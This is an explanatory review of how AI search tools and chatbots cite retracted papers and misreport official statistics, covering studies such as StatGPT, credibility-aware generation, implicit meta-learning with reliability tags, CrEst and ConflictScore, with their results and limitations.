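In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used 15 retracted articles: the ten most cited on record and five recent retractions. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article. They then asked whether the article was retracted, and why. An overview counted as correct if it left the article out or included it with a warning.

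| Tool | Articles with all five answers right | Articles that appeared in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The bottom three are tools marketed specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them rely on fixed databases that their makers don't regularly update with retraction records. Specialized sources with outdated metadata can therefore make a tool worse at this task.

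Under the strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without using the word "retracted" counted as wrong, although it would have alerted most readers. But a tool got credit for an overview even if it had just failed to find the retracted paper. The researchers later checked how often the tools found comparable articles that were not retracted. The rate was up to 90 percent, but this check used newer versions of the tools. With only 15 articles, small differences between the tools mean little.

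Adding retraction data to a search tool can greatly reduce how often it cites retracted papers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. In June 2025, Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then began to use retraction data from publishers and other sources, including Retraction Watch's database. In August it cited five of the 21, though the company may have changed other parts of its product in the meantime.

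The remaining five show why such data is hard to complete. Retraction Watch's cofounder, Ivan Oransky, told MIT Technology Review that accurate records require someone to do the work by hand, and that nobody has the resources for a comprehensive database. Publishers also use different labels, such as "correction", "expression of concern", "erratum" and "retracted", each for many possible reasons. Copies of a paper on preprint servers and personal websites may carry no label.

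### Warnings that don't reach the answer

A search tool can have a label marking a paper as retracted and still leave it out of the answer. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, compared how search tools handled two retracted papers from 2020. One was a widely criticized study of mentorship in science. The retraction of the other drew only one post on Retraction Watch, one comment on a discussion site and no mention in other journal articles.

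Ai2 ScholarQA explained the retraction of the famous paper but summarized the obscure one without a warning. Tay, a librarian, suspects it relied on criticism in later papers, which didn't exist for the obscure one. Undermind missed the famous paper's retraction but caught the obscure one's, apparently because only the obscure paper had "RETRACTED" in the title that Undermind received. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web at length, caught both. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but the results show that the same tool can succeed or fail depending on where the retraction notice appears.

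Tay also uploaded the obscure paper as a PDF and asked for a summary. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. They tended to detect the stamp only if Tay asked whether the paper was retracted. In Thelwall's test, where the prompt also asked about retraction, models nearly always detected the word in a title.

Tay therefore recommends using ordinary software to add the warning. The program would read the paper's identification number, look it up in a retraction database and attach the warning to the citation, whatever the model wrote. This would work even for a PDF with no retraction stamp.

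Views differ on whether tools should show retracted papers. Tay would leave them out by default and offer a mode that shows them clearly marked. Labenbacher and colleagues would exclude or flag them in research tools, but point out that general chatbots also serve people who study the history of science, whose subject may be a retracted paper. A user who asks about a retracted paper by name is also better off with a warning than with an empty result, which gives no reason to doubt the paper.

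Even perfect retraction data would cover only the faults that led to a formal retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates a gap of 56 percentage points in psychology between the share of published hypotheses reported as successes (about 92 percent) and the share that succeed when other researchers repeat the study (about 36 percent). Most of the papers in that gap carry no warning label.

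Chauhan argues that AI systems that search the literature, write up hypotheses and then grade them could widen the gap at each step. If the three steps multiplied the bias by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, it would grow by a factor of about 2.2. These multipliers are rough guesses from research on related problems, and Chauhan didn't measure them in a working system. Chauhan does identify a real weakness, because a grader can't take account of a retraction if the earlier steps have dropped it.

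### Wrong numbers from chatbots

The most obvious failure with official statistics is a wrong number. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) warn in *StatGPT*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, that chatbots often give incorrect figures that look reasonable. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes their test in *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026). The researchers asked for a table of economic growth in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, based on the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*.

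| How they asked ChatGPT | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication uploaded | 5 | 14% |

A full table has 56 figures, one for each of seven countries in each of eight years. The percentages presumably count individual figures. They can't count whole tables, because 34 percent of ten tables isn't a whole number. The low score with the publication uploaded is surprising, since the model no longer had to remember or search for anything. That score comes from only five prompts, but it suggests that supplying the right document isn't enough when the answer is in a large table.

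These rates don't show what kind of mistakes the model made. The IMF revises its figures from one edition to the next, so some wrong answers may be figures from an earlier edition. Others match no official series. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) describes a chatbot that put a debt ratio at 117.1 percent of GDP. The IMF's October 2024 edition had 123.256 percent for gross debt and 97.594 percent for net debt. The chatbot's answer lies between the two, so a user who had a rough idea of either could easily accept it. Tebrake mainly fears that plausible results will lead people to ignore the general disclaimers in AI products.

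The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) reports each answer from a small British trial, which makes the errors easier to diagnose. On June 4 and 5, 2025, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of tools how much the UK's GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. They treated the current ONS figures as correct.

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
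|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS, current figures | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

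Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. ChatGPT refused to answer when asked again, and Perplexity gave different numbers every time. A version of Meta's Llama without web access gave different numbers on each of four attempts.

Nellis and Furness found two ONS pages that gave different 1973 figures for what looked like the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised the first two quarters at some point between 2018 and 2025. The House of Lords website also had figures that differed from the current ones. In an interview for Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blamed the models' errors mainly on searches that selected old pages with outdated figures.

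ChatGPT's answer was off by 0.1 points in the first two quarters, which the ONS had revised, and right in the other two. ChatGPT may therefore have correctly copied an old version of an official table.

Google's summary may contain a different mistake, giving real growth rates compared with a year earlier when the question was about change from one quarter to the next. The four correct quarterly rates compound to 3.7 percent over the year, which is one of the two figures Google gave for the last quarter. Perplexity's answer is harder to explain this way, because it showed the economy growing in all four quarters and changed with each attempt.

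These possible causes need different remedies. A revision date would help a tool avoid the old table, and a clear description of the measure would help it avoid the annual growth rates. Neither would help a model that makes up numbers without checking a source. The trial used only one question, and most of the tools have changed since. When Nellis and Furness returned in September 2025, Gemini was already giving consistent answers across Google's products.

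### Right numbers without their caveats

Both tests score only the numbers. In the earlier example, the statistics office published a provisional growth figure of 0.6 percent and later revised it to 0.3. A chatbot that answered "0.6 percent" before the revision would count as fully correct, whether or not it mentioned that the figure was provisional. High or low accuracy on figures therefore doesn't show how often chatbots leave out caveats.

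In July 2026, the OECD, an international organization of mostly wealthy countries, described how statistics lose their caveats. Statistics used to go fairly directly from an agency's website to the reader, but now they often pass through several digital intermediaries that find, interpret and redistribute them. Along the way, a figure can lose the agency's name, its reference period, a footnote about revisions, or the notes on method that readers need to judge whether it answers their question.

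A model can state a provisional figure as if it were final even when no intermediary makes a mistake. Suppose the statistics office publishes growth of 0.6 percent with the code for a provisional value and a note that a revision will follow. A news site reports the number but leaves out the code, which few of its readers would understand. A search tool finds the news article because its wording is closer to the user's question than the office's table. The model then answers that the economy grew by 0.6 percent, as its source did. When the office later revises the figure to 0.3 percent, the news article stays online unchanged.

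The model in this example couldn't have repeated the caveat, because it never received it. A fair test would have to supply the caveat and check whether the model's answer included it. A test that starts with a question and scores only the final answer can't show whether the model left the caveat out or the search returned a copy without it.

In Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Verhulst and Zable describe how duplicated datasets and outdated versions leave users unsure who produced a figure and whom to ask about it. They want AI systems to name the producer and, where possible, get the figure from the producer directly.

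The OECD's account is plausible, but its evidence is mostly indirect. It cites Thelwall and colleagues' study of retracted papers to show that AI systems don't keep track of revisions and withdrawals. That study gave one small model only titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence of how a current chatbot with web access treats a revised statistic. The OECD also cites research in which accuracy was 90.7 percent on well-structured policy texts and 85.6 percent on less structured ones. The difference is modest and reflects how often the answers were correct, not whether they kept the caveats.

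Short answers may also leave out caveats. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, and its partners tested models including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o on more than 22,000 artificially generated questions about UK government services. The models were generally accurate but sometimes badly wrong, and their accuracy fell when the researchers made them answer more concisely. The institute takes this as a sign that models don't prioritize the government's own information.

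Another possible reason is that official advice contains many conditions, which are the easiest part to cut. Qwen3-32B, for instance, told a small charity to follow the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the deadline. Statistics have fewer such conditions, but a revision note is just as easy to cut from a one-line answer.

### Having the model write a query

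StatGPT, the system that Tebrake and colleagues propose, keeps the language model from producing the number at all. The Market Research Society's description of the system can be broken into four steps:

1. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as how much Canada's economy grew in 2024.
2. A language model translates the question into a query in the SDMX format, which specifies details such as the dataset, country, indicator and year.
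3. The query goes to the data provider, whose system returns the published figure.
4. A language model uses the returned data to write the answer.

Tebrake and colleagues write that this returns the exact published figure "every time." That is credible for the third step, because a database returns the figure stored in it. The method also avoids outdated copies, as long as the provider's database holds the latest revision.

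Errors can still enter in the second step. A user who asks about US inflation could mean any of several price indexes. Verhulst and Zable warn that if the metadata lacks detail, a system may treat whichever indicator is easiest to find as "inflation". It would then return an exact official number for the wrong measure, and the user would have less reason to doubt it than a number from an ordinary chatbot.

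The fourth step determines whether the reader sees a caveat. SDMX data can include the status codes described earlier, so a provisional figure can arrive marked P. The model could then say that the figure is likely to be revised, or it could omit the status, as o3 and Gemini did with the stamp on the retracted paper. A developer could prevent this omission by having ordinary software print the status next to the number, much as Tay suggests for retractions.

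There is little independent evidence on how well the whole system works. The accuracy rates of 14 to 34 percent are for ChatGPT without StatGPT, so they show how large the problem is but not how much StatGPT helps. Nellis and Furness had seen only demonstrations when they wrote their report in 2025, and they couldn't have tried their own question because StatGPT had no connection to the UK's national data services. They considered the approach sound in principle and urged the IMF's team to connect it to British sources for testing.

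Tebrake and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no new system. The user starts with a broad question, narrows it to a specific dataset and only then asks for the figure. This may help the model find the right table, but the user has to know roughly which dataset to use.

### Richer metadata and the experiments to test it

Queries work only if the data comes with good descriptions. Bogdanova, Erdem and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and publishes financial statistics, explain in *Enhancing metadata with generative AI* (2024) that models need these descriptions more than people do. An economist who sees a column of percentages can often work out from experience what they measure, while a model may lack that background and need the description in writing.

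A statistician may spend several minutes checking one short description of how the bank compiled a single data series. To reduce this work, the bank built an editing tool in which a language model revises the descriptions and a statistician accepts, changes or rejects each revision. This review matters because a mistake in the metadata could spread to every system that relies on it. The tool makes metadata easier to produce, but that doesn't show whether better metadata leads to better answers.

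In May 2025 the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology proposed a way to test that. Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data*, want agencies to go beyond "machine-readable" data, which software can open, to "machine-understandable" data, which also conveys what the figures mean. To set a baseline, agencies would first ask several chatbots for figures such as the latest unemployment rate, then record which sources the chatbots used, whether the answers were right and what might have caused any errors.

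Agencies would next improve one or two important data products. They might add descriptions of variables, units and the time of the last update, and support simple requests such as "give me the latest value". They could also try the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI assistants retrieve data from outside systems. A follow-up assessment would show whether the changes had helped, and agencies would share the results and repeat the cycle.

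Comparing a chatbot's answers before and after agencies improve a dataset could mislead them, because chatbots change quickly. Copilot's answer about 1973 went from wrong to right between two attempts with the same prompt, although nobody had improved the data. Agencies would learn more by giving the same model the old and new versions of a dataset on the same day and repeating the test many times.

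The proposed baseline also concentrates on sources and accuracy, so it could miss answers that omit a caveat. Agencies could add a test for this with little extra work. They would ask a model for a figure that their own table marks as provisional and count how often the answer says the figure is provisional. They would then repeat the question with the mark removed, to check that the mark had prompted the warning. Running the test both with the table supplied and with an ordinary web search would show whether caveats are lost in the search or in the model's answer.

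## Attempts to train models to use quality labels

A caveat is useful only if the model takes it into account. Researchers have tried to make models use such information at three stages: pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text; fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a smaller set of examples; and generating an answer. The models they trained were small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

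### Source addresses during pretraining

Ordinary pretraining gives a model documents with nothing to show where they came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain before each document, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and trained the model to predict the document but not the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10 percent of training so that the model would also work without them. On ten standard tests without domains, models with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 percent with this method, 55.7 percent after ordinary pretraining, and 50.3 percent when the final phase was skipped.

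Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens of text to reach 56.7 percent, while training with the addresses needed 160 billion, a third less. The gain in the score itself was only one point, and three of the ten test scores fell. The researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once. But they found gains at four model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and with three collections of text, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

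The names of the websites did not matter. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, so that Wikipedia articles still shared a code but a meaningless one, the average stayed at 56.7 percent. Topic labels such as "technology leader biography" gave 56.6 percent, and the ending of the address alone, such as "org", gave 56.2 percent.

The benefit therefore seems to come from grouping related documents. Gao and colleagues offer two possible reasons, both consistent with their results. The model may learn from the documents which groups are most useful and prioritize them, or it may just better organize the information, without distinguishing the groups by quality.

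Web addresses can also steer the model after training. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent without an address, 60.9 percent when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also improved the score. The address affects what kind of text the model writes, which is different from how far it believes a source. That invented addresses worked also suggests that a reassuring name, which anyone can register, can be enough to produce the effect.

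Models can also be trained with dates in place of addresses. Gao and colleagues trace this idea to Dhingra and colleagues, who used timestamps to train "time-aware" language models in 2022. A date before each article could let a model connect a prime minister's name with that person's years in office, which a model trained the ordinary way has to infer from clues in the text. Random codes may not work as well for dates, because a code could group articles from the same year but wouldn't show that 2024 comes after 2019.

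### Useful facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied a similar method using biographies of invented people, which let them estimate how many bits of information a model had stored. Each biography contained six facts, such as a birth date and an employer. When each fact appeared 100 times in training and there was no other text, models stored about one bit per parameter.

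The researchers then added seven tokens of junk for every token of useful text. The useful facts still appeared 100 times each, but the models stored only a twentieth as much information about them. Putting one special token before every useful passage reduced this drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits of useful facts without junk, 5 million with junk, and 50 million with junk and the special token.

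The models had to learn during training, without being told, that the text after the token was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, but it was a much cleaner signal than a real domain because it appeared on all the useful text. Even without the token, showing the useful facts 300 times instead of 100 reduced the loss in knowledge capacity to a factor of 3.

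"Useful" in this experiment depended on how often the training text covered a person, so a false biography would have counted as useful if it appeared often enough. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) point out this difference in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In their experiment, a statement is useful if it agrees with other things the model reads.

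### Tags that change what a model absorbs

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started with Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person a random alias. Short "definitions" connected aliases to names, and each began with one of two tags, both random strings of six characters. The experiment had two training stages and a test:

1. The model reads definitions, along with separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fit the answers. One says that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and the answers describe xyz as a queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag never fit. One says that "abc" is Socrates, but the answers say that abc lived in the UK.
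2. The model reads only new definitions, some with each tag. For example, one with the reliable tag says that "bgn" is Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag says that "qwe" is Curie.
3. The researchers ask about the new aliases. If the model answers that qwe was a scientist, it has probably absorbed the definition.

The model learned more of the new definitions that had the reliable tag than of those without it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage of training changed how the model learned in the second, even though they used no special training method. They describe the differences as "small but significant".

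Several controls support this interpretation. The second stage contained no questions, so the model gained nothing in training by treating the tags differently. It learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so it hadn't skipped the unreliable ones. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so the accidental meaning of a particular string can't explain the result. They also asked about aliases the model had never seen, to account for answers it could guess, such as a person's gender.

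Another test varied how often the tags were right. The model ignored tags that gave no information about whether a definition fit the answers, and more informative tags influenced it more. This is roughly what a careful reader would do. But when the tags were right 95 percent of the time, the model learned to follow them over direct evidence. It absorbed false definitions tagged reliable more than true ones tagged unreliable, even though the first stage included answers that showed which definitions were true.

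When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen, than on those with the reliable tag. They say they are unsure why, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable tag. When they combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

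The researchers reproduced the main effect with questions about films and books, with Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and in a small image classifier. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. They also report it in T5, a model with a different design, but are more cautious about this result in their appendix. Accuracy fell during one version of the T5 experiment, and another showed no clear effect. The effect generally required the person's name to come last in the definition.

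The effect may come from how training updates a model's parameters. After the first stage, the update from a definition with the reliable tag pointed in a direction more similar to the update from the matching answers, so learning the definition would also improve the answers. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples per update, as this explanation predicts, but the model also did worse on everything, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

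The model seems to retain little information about the tag itself. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the definition's tag from the model's activations while it answered a question. With the standard word order, the classifier did no better than guessing. A model trained this way might therefore learn less from weak sources but still be unable to warn a reader that a particular fact came from one.

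Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and note that they still need to reproduce the effect with the kind of text real models learn from. In such text, agreement between documents is an imperfect sign of truth. The researchers warn that a widespread conspiracy theory could make its sources look reliable, because the documents that repeat it support one another.

### Training a model to follow credibility labels

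Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use labels in its context. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this credibility-aware generation in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. To create training examples, they used a search program to score how well each passage matched a question, then converted the scores into labels of high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labeled passages and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They then replaced the original answers with these explanations and trained Llama 2 and Mistral models on the resulting examples.

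They describe the training set as about 15,000 examples, although the counts in their appendix add up to 27,440.

The table compares the trained version of Llama 2 7B with prompting. In the news tests, 80 percent of the documents were outdated or irrelevant, and in the quiz, 75 percent were fabricated.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, no labels | Llama 2 7B, labels in prompt | Llama 2 7B, trained | ChatGPT, labels in prompt |
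|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 31.2% | 17.6% | 57.8% | 40.2% |
| Questions about recent news | 43.3% | 48.6% | 82.6% | 67.3% |
| News quiz with fabricated articles | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% | 40.8% |

Labels alone did little to improve Llama's scores and sometimes lowered them, while training raised them greatly. On the multiple-choice quiz, which has four options per question, the untrained model did worse than random guessing, presumably because it treated the fabricated articles as true.

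The trained models' advantage over stronger models was less clear. When only half the quiz articles were fabricated, ChatGPT with labels in the prompt scored 60.4 percent, while the trained Llama models scored 47.3 and 52.9 percent. The trained Mistral model scored highest, at 67.9 percent.

A better prompt also closed much of the gap. When Pan and colleagues told ChatGPT to analyze the content and credibility of each document, it scored 80.6 percent on recent news and 45.0 percent on the harder version of the quiz, about the same as the trained Llama 2 7B. The same prompt helped the untrained Llama 2 13B much less; it scored 47.8 and 27.3 percent. Training may therefore matter most for models that can't follow a detailed instruction about labels. The ChatGPT version in these tests dates from June 2023, so newer models may need the training even less.

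It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels. Pan and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 2 7B on the same data without labels, and it did much worse, but it also learned from the original answers instead of the explanations. A fairer comparison would keep the explanations and shuffle the labels.

### Relevance is not reliability

A critic could object that these models never learned about credibility, because every training label came from a relevance score. The program scored passages highly if they matched the question, whether they came from a statistics office or an anonymous forum. In the growth example, a forum post with the exact wording of the user's question could get a "high" label, and the office's table a "low" one.

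Labels in the news tests took more into account. Pan and colleagues started with relevance, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and subtracted a level for each full period of a set length between a document's publication and the question. They then compared the result with a score for the source and used whichever was lower:

credibility = lower of (relevance − age penalty, but at least 1) and source score

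Suppose an article has high relevance and a good source but appeared three weeks before the question, and the period is two weeks. One full period has passed, so its relevance falls from 3 to 2 and it gets a "medium" label. If the article were fabricated, its low source score would make the label "low".

The trained models did well in these tests even though their training labels had nothing to do with age or source. This partly answers the objection, because what the models learned wasn't limited to relevance. But they learned to rely on passages labeled "high", whatever the reason for the label. The researchers had identified the fabricated articles before the models saw them.

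Combining relevance and reliability in one label also loses information, because a genuine article that matches the question poorly gets the same "low" label as a fabricated article that matches it well. This may explain why ChatGPT scored only 29.1 percent on the quiz when the researchers deleted every document with a low label, compared with 40.8 percent when it saw all the documents with their labels. Deleting only fabricated articles should have made the quiz easier.

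Pan and colleagues replaced the program's labels with perfect ones, which marked the passages needed for the answer as high and everything else as low. With these labels, the trained Llama 2 7B improved by an average of 14.4 percentage points across three tests, and on one of them its score rose from 34.0 to 62.6 percent. Since the model gained this much from perfect labels, false ones would probably lower its scores substantially. Swapping the high and low labels would test this.

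### Keeping a preference when a claim is repeated

Schuster and colleagues focused on the narrower problem of repetition. In their experiments, repeating a social media claim could reverse a model's preference for a government source, and a warning in the prompt only partly restored that preference. They tried to correct this weakness through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

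The "teacher" was the original Gemma 3 4B, and the "student" was a copy with a small set of adjustable parameters. The teacher saw two contradictory tables, once each. The student saw the same pair, and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training then minimized a loss with two parts:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

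D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first part keeps the student close to the teacher in ordinary cases. The second penalizes the student if repetition changes its answer.

Suppose the teacher gives a newspaper's claim a probability of 0.60. The student gives it 0.55 when each table appears once, but 0.20 when the rival table appears twice. The two divergences are about 0.005 and 0.38, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.31. Nearly all of the loss comes from the case with the repeated table, so training mainly corrects that error.

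The researchers trained the student on 1,500 pairs of tables about 12 fictional entities, with only newspapers and private individuals as sources. They tested it on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources. The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

| Comparison | Shift caused by repetition, before → after | Preference for government without repetition, before → after |
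|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The first row is the basis for the headline result, a 79.2 percent reduction in repetition bias with 72.5 percent of the original preference retained. The student handled types of source it hadn't seen in training, so it had learned more than a rule about newspapers. But the "after" figures reflect both the training and a prompt that told the student to consider its sources, so they don't show the effect of training alone.

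In the second row, the preference for government nearly tripled, although the loss was supposed to keep it constant. The change may be an improvement, since the original preference was very weak, but the method isn't designed to produce the right strength. The student copies the teacher's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

The method also doesn't teach the difference between a copy and an independent confirmation. After training, the student's preferences differed less between cases where two social media users shared one table and cases where they had one each. Treating these cases more alike is a mistake if the two users checked the fact separately.

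### Estimating credibility from agreement

Someone has to supply the labels that Pan and colleagues' models follow. In *CrEst*, Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025) calculate a substitute while the model is answering, without human labels or extra training of that model. They write that Pan and colleagues' labels came from human annotators, but a search program produced them, as described above.

It uses weak supervision, a way of combining several imperfect signals without knowing in advance which are right. Another model first converts each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places documents with similar meanings close together. CrEst assumes that an ideal true document exists somewhere in this space and estimates each document's distance from it. With three documents, A, B and C, the formula for A is

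A's distance from the truth = ½ × (distance A to B + distance A to C − distance B to C)

All the distances are squared. Suppose A and B are 2 apart, and each is 6 from C. A's distance from the truth is then ½ × (2 + 6 − 6) = 1. B's is also 1, and C's is 5. The credibility score is 1 divided by the distance from the truth, so A and B score 1 and C scores 0.2.

The formula works if the documents' errors are independent, but it can fail when one document copies another. If A and B are identical forum posts, the distance between them is zero. If both are still 6 from C, the formula estimates that the posts are at zero distance from the truth and C is at 6, even if C is the official table. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when most of the documents are unreliable, which they consider rare, but here one unreliable source and a single copy of it are enough to make it fail.

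CrEst can pass its scores to the model in two ways. It can put them in the prompt, run the model once for each of several embedding models, and choose the answer most similar to the others. If a developer has access to the model's internals, CrEst can instead multiply the model's attention to each document by that document's score. The table shows the share of responses that contained the correct answer.

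| Model and test | No scores | Scores in the prompt | Scores through attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 43.0% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Nemo, HotpotQA | 45.6% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Gemma 7B, HotpotQA | 26.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 7B, Natural Questions | 42.7% | 73.8% | 45.6% |

Most scores improved, but the gains varied greatly, even for the same model, and another method did better than CrEst in some comparisons. InstructRAG, which has a model reason about how relevant each document is, scored 64.8 percent with Mistral Nemo on HotpotQA. Combining it with CrEst's attention method raised the score to 72.5 percent.

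These tests mostly measure whether CrEst can distinguish documents that contain the answer from documents that don't. Adila and colleagues also ran a test closer to the problem of unreliable sources. They replaced the correct answer in some documents with another word of the same kind, and as they altered more documents, the distances among altered and genuine documents became harder to tell apart. This is a serious limitation for official statistics, where a table that gives growth of 0.6 percent and a revised one that gives 0.3 percent may have almost the same embedding. Agreement between documents also can't show which figure the office has reviewed.

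### Conflict feedback and a trust check

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that breaks a model's answer into separate claims and checks each one against every document. If some documents support a claim and others contradict it, the program marks the claim as conflicting. One of the paper's scores is the share of an answer's claims marked this way, so lower is better.

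Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims hardly changed this score. When GPT-5.4-Mini wrote reports from contradictory documents, 51.3 percent of its claims had conflicts without the instructions and 50.2 percent with them. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 53.9 to 55.8 percent. The score may be too harsh, because if a model writes that one source reports growth and another reports a decline, the program may count two one-sided claims even though the whole passage is balanced.

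Liu and colleagues also used the conflicts as feedback. On TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, a model first answered using ten search results. The researchers then showed it the conflicts in its answer and asked it to answer again. In a small extra trial, they asked the open model gpt-oss-20b to assess how trustworthy the documents were before it revised its answer.

| Method, gpt-oss-20b | Right answers |
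|---|---|
| Search results only | 82.60% |
| Search results and an instruction to consider the evidence carefully | 83.87% |
| Conflict feedback | 85.03% |
| Conflict feedback and a trust assessment | 85.19% |

TruthfulQA has about 800 questions, so the trust assessment added roughly one right answer, which could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and the gain modest, but suggest that awareness of conflicts could work well with information about source reliability.

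The trial also had little room to show a benefit, since the model already answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. The model had no revision history for the sources or record of who had checked them, so it could judge them only from their content and what it had learned in training.

In one of the errors, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it. After receiving conflict feedback, it changed its answer because several documents that looked authoritative said chewing gum was illegal. A trust assessment based on appearance would probably have supported the wrong answer.

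### Obeying, inferring and doubting

The methods differ in where they get information about quality and in what they do when it is wrong.

| Method | Source of the quality signal | Likely effect of a wrong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' addresses | The document's web domain | Unknown, since random codes worked equally well |
| Allen-Zhu and Li's token | A mark on all useful text | The model spends capacity on marked junk |
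| Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags | The tag's record in earlier training | A usually reliable tag makes false statements easier to absorb |
| Pan and colleagues' labels | A label in the prompt | The model follows the wrong passage |
| Schuster and colleagues' distillation | The original model's preferences | The student keeps the mistaken preference |
| CrEst | Agreement between documents | Copies look credible |
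| Liu and colleagues' trust assessment | The model's own judgment | Authoritative-looking errors survive |

Pan and colleagues' method mainly teaches a model to follow labels. This is useful when the labels come from a competent organization, such as a statistical agency that marks a value as provisional. Some labels may not need special training, since large models could already use a stated limit on a fact's validity. Following labels becomes a problem as the model improves, because a label that is sometimes wrong can help a weaker model but harm a stronger one.

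CrEst and the trust assessment infer quality without labels, which is necessary because most web pages have none. But they can't recover information that isn't in the documents. For example, the text of a first growth estimate doesn't show that the statistics office later revised it.

To doubt a label, a model needs other evidence and must learn how often the label is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with imperfect tags comes closest to meeting these conditions. The model learned how informative the tags were, but trusted a good tag too much when the evidence contradicted it.

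A developer could adapt Pan and colleagues' procedure to teach a model to judge whether a quality label is correct. Some training examples would have labels that are wrong at a known rate, along with clues that expose the error, such as an impossible date in a passage marked "high". Others would have correct labels on surprising but true statements, so that the model couldn't succeed by distrusting every label. Testing the model on labels with a different error rate would show whether it had learned to judge them or had only memorized the error rate in training.

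The scoring would also have to change. Pan and colleagues trained their models to write explanations that mention credibility, so the answers could include a caveat for the reader. But their main measure checks only whether the response contains the correct answer, so a correct response gets the same score whether it explains why a source is weak or doesn't mention the source at all.
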